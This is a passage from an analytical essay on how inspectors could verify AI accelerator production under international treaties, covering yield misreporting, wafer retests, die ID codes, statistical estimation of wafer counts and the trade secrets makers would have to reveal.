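These gaps can be large. Officials disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokaimura in Japan had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than they had expected. The shortfall was about 3 per cent, enough for 25 bombs, according to the newspaper Dawn. An official blamed most of it on poor measurement and miscalculation, and Japan reported the shortfall to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such explanations can be true. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that the operator at Tokaimura found 70 kg of missing plutonium that year as dust inside 17 glove boxes.

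Inspectors compare a gap with their estimate of the plant's measurement error. A gap within that error doesn't prove that nothing is missing. CNIC's *Data*, a page by a Japanese campaign group, warns that yearly gaps of less than a bomb's worth of material can add up to more than that over several years. Seals and cameras therefore supplement the accounts.

Dies are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects, and the wafer's layout fixes their number. According to the U.S. Department of Energy entry, MUF should be zero for countable items, and any other value needs investigation. In the example, 9.6 million die sites enter the account each year. If 3.84 million dies leave as products and the factory destroys 5.76 million rejects, the account balances. If the maker has taken 960,000 good dies out of the reject pile, inspectors will see only 4.8 million destroyed,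 and MUF will be 960,000.

The comparison with plutonium accounting also fails in another way that helps a chipmaker who wants to cheat. An operator's records don't change what plutonium is, but a chipmaker designs the test that decides whether a die counts as good. A die with too few working cores for one product may be usable in another, so the declared yield can be false even when every die is present.

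### Retesting wafers and rejects

Wafer-test maps record the result for every die on a wafer, so they give both the yield and the number of die sites. Because the maker produces the maps, inspectors would need to check some of them. They could pick finished wafers at random and watch the maker's own equipment test those wafers.

Inspectors could estimate yield from a small number of wafers. Suppose yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an illustrative figure. The average yield of 100 random wafers would then have a 90 per cent range of about 1.6 points either side. With ten wafers, the range would be about 5 points either side, which would still make it hard to pass off a true yield of 50 per cent as 40. Inspectors should spread the checks over the year, because yield rises as the factory learns. A production run staged for inspectors would be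 less reliable, since the maker could run it badly on purpose.

The maker might also set its tester to fail good dies. Inspectors could expose this by retesting rejects on equipment they trust. In the example, one declared reject in six works, so a random sample of 17 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good die. If only 1 per cent of the declared rejects, or 57,600 dies, were good, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

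Both checks fail if the maker can remove the good dies before inspectors choose their sample, so custody of the rejects matters as much as testing them. Rejects often leave the factory attached to the wafer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, notes that wafers then go to dicing and packaging plants, which are less concentrated than the factories, and calls for verified transport at each step. Monitoring lorries at the factory gates would be a poor substitute, because 960,000 dies of the 910C's size, at the usual wafer thickness, contain only about half a cubic metre of silicon.

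Destroying rejected dies under supervision would remove most of a maker's incentive to report good dies as bad, because the maker would lose those dies. The 2025 draft treaty has such a rule, which counts defective chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The treaty leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a bare die that was never packaged. Such a rule would also need an exception for failed dies that engineers study to improve yield, and inspectors would have to track those dies.

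Teardowns of sold chips contribute much less, because they help to fix the number of die sites but reveal little about yield.

### Codes fused into the dies

Many dies carry an electronic chip ID, or ECID, that can link them to a wafer. The maker writes this ID by burning fuses during wafer test. An industry standard from 2013 sets the general format, and a basic code records the die's position on the wafer, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2017).

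Some makers publish what their codes contain. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers*, a datasheet page, describes a 64-bit number that holds the production lot, the wafer number and the die's X and Y coordinates. Nvidia's *System ECID Information* covers a 512-bit code on the DRIVE platform for cars, but describes it only as holding system information from the manufacturer. It remains unclear whether Nvidia's data-centre accelerators or Huawei's Ascends record lot, wafer and position.

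The blogger nacicankaya infers in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC has kept a record of the code in every AI chip it made. This is plausible, because factories use such codes to trace failures, but TSMC hasn't confirmed it. An inspector can read a code through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could later corrupt the code by blowing more fuses, but couldn't write an arbitrary new one without exposing the silicon and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam.

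### Estimating wafers from a sample of chips

If the codes have not been falsified, inspectors can estimate the number of wafers without the factory's records. They would pick accelerators at random from everywhere the chips are used or stored, and read the code on one die in each. Reading both dies of a 910C would distort the estimate, because the two may come from the same wafer.

If the factory numbers its lots in sequence, the highest number in the sample shows roughly how many there were. The Allies used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. For a sample of k chips whose highest lot number is m, the estimate is:

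> lots = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

The highest number in the sample is usually a little below the true total, by about the average gap between the sampled numbers, so the formula adds that gap to the highest number. Suppose each lot has 25 wafers, so the factory in the example starts 4,800 lots a year. If the highest lot number among 50 chips is 4,710, the estimate is 4,803 lots, or about 120,000 wafers. Inspectors could be 90 per cent confident that the number of lots was between 4,710 and about 4,930.

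Real lot numbers may skip values or also cover the factory's phone chips. Counting how often two sampled chips come from the same wafer avoids both problems, since coincidences become rarer as the number of wafers grows. If n chips come from W wafers with g sold dies on each, then:

> expected pairs = n(n − 1)/2 × (g − 1)/(gW − 1)

With 5,000 chips, 120,000 wafers and 32 sold dies per wafer, this gives 101 pairs. Inspectors who found 101 pairs would therefore estimate about 120,000 wafers, with an uncertainty factor of about 1.18 from chance variation. They could use a rough value of g, because (g − 1)/g changes only from 0.95 to 0.98 as g goes from 20 to 60. The sample must be large, because 1,000 chips would give about four pairs, too few to be much use.

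Dividing the number of dies in all known accelerators by the number of die sites on the wafers gives the yield, which here is 3.84 million divided by 9.6 million, or 40 per cent. But this is the false yield that the maker declared, because the hidden dies are not among the known accelerators and the sample can't reveal them. The sample would expose a maker that declared too few wafers. If all 3.84 million dies had come from 60,000 wafers, for example, it should contain about 205 pairs instead of 101.

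Codes are more useful when a hidden die is found, perhaps in a smuggler's shipment or an inspected data centre. Each code identifies one position on one wafer, so a single chip is enough to show that the factory's map is wrong if the map marks that position as a reject.

A sample that isn't random can badly mislead inspectors. If the maker steered them towards chips from half its wafers, they would find twice as many pairs from the same wafer and estimate half the true number of wafers. Customers who buy whole lots could cause the same error unintentionally. Advance notice makes steering easier. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a pending US bill on chip smuggling for listing "periodic" audits at the buyer's site without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

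False codes are a harder problem because the maker writes the codes. It could give hidden dies copies of declared codes, or scramble the lot and wafer numbers so that outsiders can't read them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, don't consider basic serial numbers robust against an adversary. A fingerprint based on physical differences between chips could expose a copied code, but only if inspectors had recorded the genuine die's fingerprint. SEMI's *stopping counterfeits with physics* describes such fingerprints as harder to spoof.

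### What treaty proposals say about the factory

Several proposals treat counting chips at the factory as one of the easier parts of verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that finding the world total "may be relatively straightforward", because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting factories to determine how many chips they produce and of what type. Scher and Thiergart rate such inspections, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year.

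An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests detecting under-reported factory production by putting instruments on the machines, tracking purchases of materials and continuously monitoring what leaves the site. Instruments and purchase records would help to catch a maker that processed extra wafers, but not one that lied about yield, because a good die takes the same machine time and materials as a bad one. Monitoring what leaves the site could help with yield, but inspectors would have to tell good dies from bad ones on the same wafer.

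Registries have a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that auditors compare registry entries with factory logs, shipping papers and buyers' records. If the factory had logged the 960,000 hidden dies as scrap from the beginning, its logs and the registry would agree.

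Neither the appendix on under-reporting nor the account of factory counting in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* mentions yield. The 2025 draft treaty comes closest to covering it, because it monitors testing and packaging as well as fabrication, but its articles on chips set no allowance for errors in yield and leave the monitoring methods to an annex.

### What makers would have to reveal

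Chipmakers have good reasons to keep yield secret. The Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* describes it as a key indicator of a chipmaker's capabilities. Anyone who knows the yield and the cost of a wafer can work out what each die costs, which helps customers bargain and rivals set prices. For SMIC, disclosure would also show the US government how well its export controls are working.

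In 2023 the US government required companies applying for chip subsidies to submit wafer numbers, production volumes and yields. KED Global, a Korean business news service, reported growing frustration at Samsung and SK Hynix and quoted a complaint that some requirements were "hardly acceptable". NIST, the US agency that runs the programme, said that the law exempts trade secrets from public release, but that it might share applicants' data with other parts of the government. A company would risk more by giving such data to inspectors from a rival country.

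Inspectors need to know how many dies work and where the rest went, but not why they failed. The maker could give them monthly totals and keep the wafer maps, except those for wafers the inspectors retest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking AI models and training on computers secured by both sides, which would take in confidential data and release only a short verdict. Such computers could also compare wafer maps with shipping and destruction records and report only mismatches.

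A maker could also commit to its records without showing them. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC combine all its die codes into a short string, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Changing any code would change the hash, so if TSMC later had to open its records, inspectors could check that nobody had edited them.

A hash can't show that the records were true when they were hashed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments may be able to make companies falsify records. nacicankaya thinks this far-fetched for past production, since someone would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to want secret ones. Once a treaty is in force, governments would have that reason from the start of production, so inspectors would need physical checks as well.

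### How far each measure would narrow the range

In the earlier worked example, an estimate of 171,000 accelerators had a 90 per cent range of 95,000 to 306,000, or a factor of 1.79 either way. The table adds different kinds of evidence to that example. The precision figures for die codes and retested wafers come from the calculations above, and the other values are illustrative.

| Evidence added | What it fixes | New uncertainty in that factor | Uncertainty in the total |
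|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Unchanged | 1.79 |
| Teardown of sold chips | Die sites | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| 5,000 honest die codes | AI wafers | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| Verified wafer records | AI wafers | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| Retests of 100 random wafers | Sellable yield | 1.04 | 1.52 |
| Wafer records and retests | AI wafers and sellable yield | 1.02 and 1.04 | 1.12 |
| The same, plus wafer maps and a count of packages | All of the factors | 1.04 or better | 1.05 |

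Together, wafer records and retests narrow the range to between about 153,000 and 192,000 accelerators. Die codes barely narrow it further once inspectors have verified the wafer records, but they still help trace hidden dies.

Even the best of these ranges may be too wide for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise using methods based on sampling. In the factory with 10,000 wafers a month, an error of 1.6 percentage points in yield amounts to about 154,000 dies a year, enough for 58,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses. If inspectors had full custody of the rejects and found no working dies in a random sample of 300, they could be 95 per cent confident that the maker had mislabelled fewer than 58,000 working dies as rejects, enough for about 22,000 910Cs.
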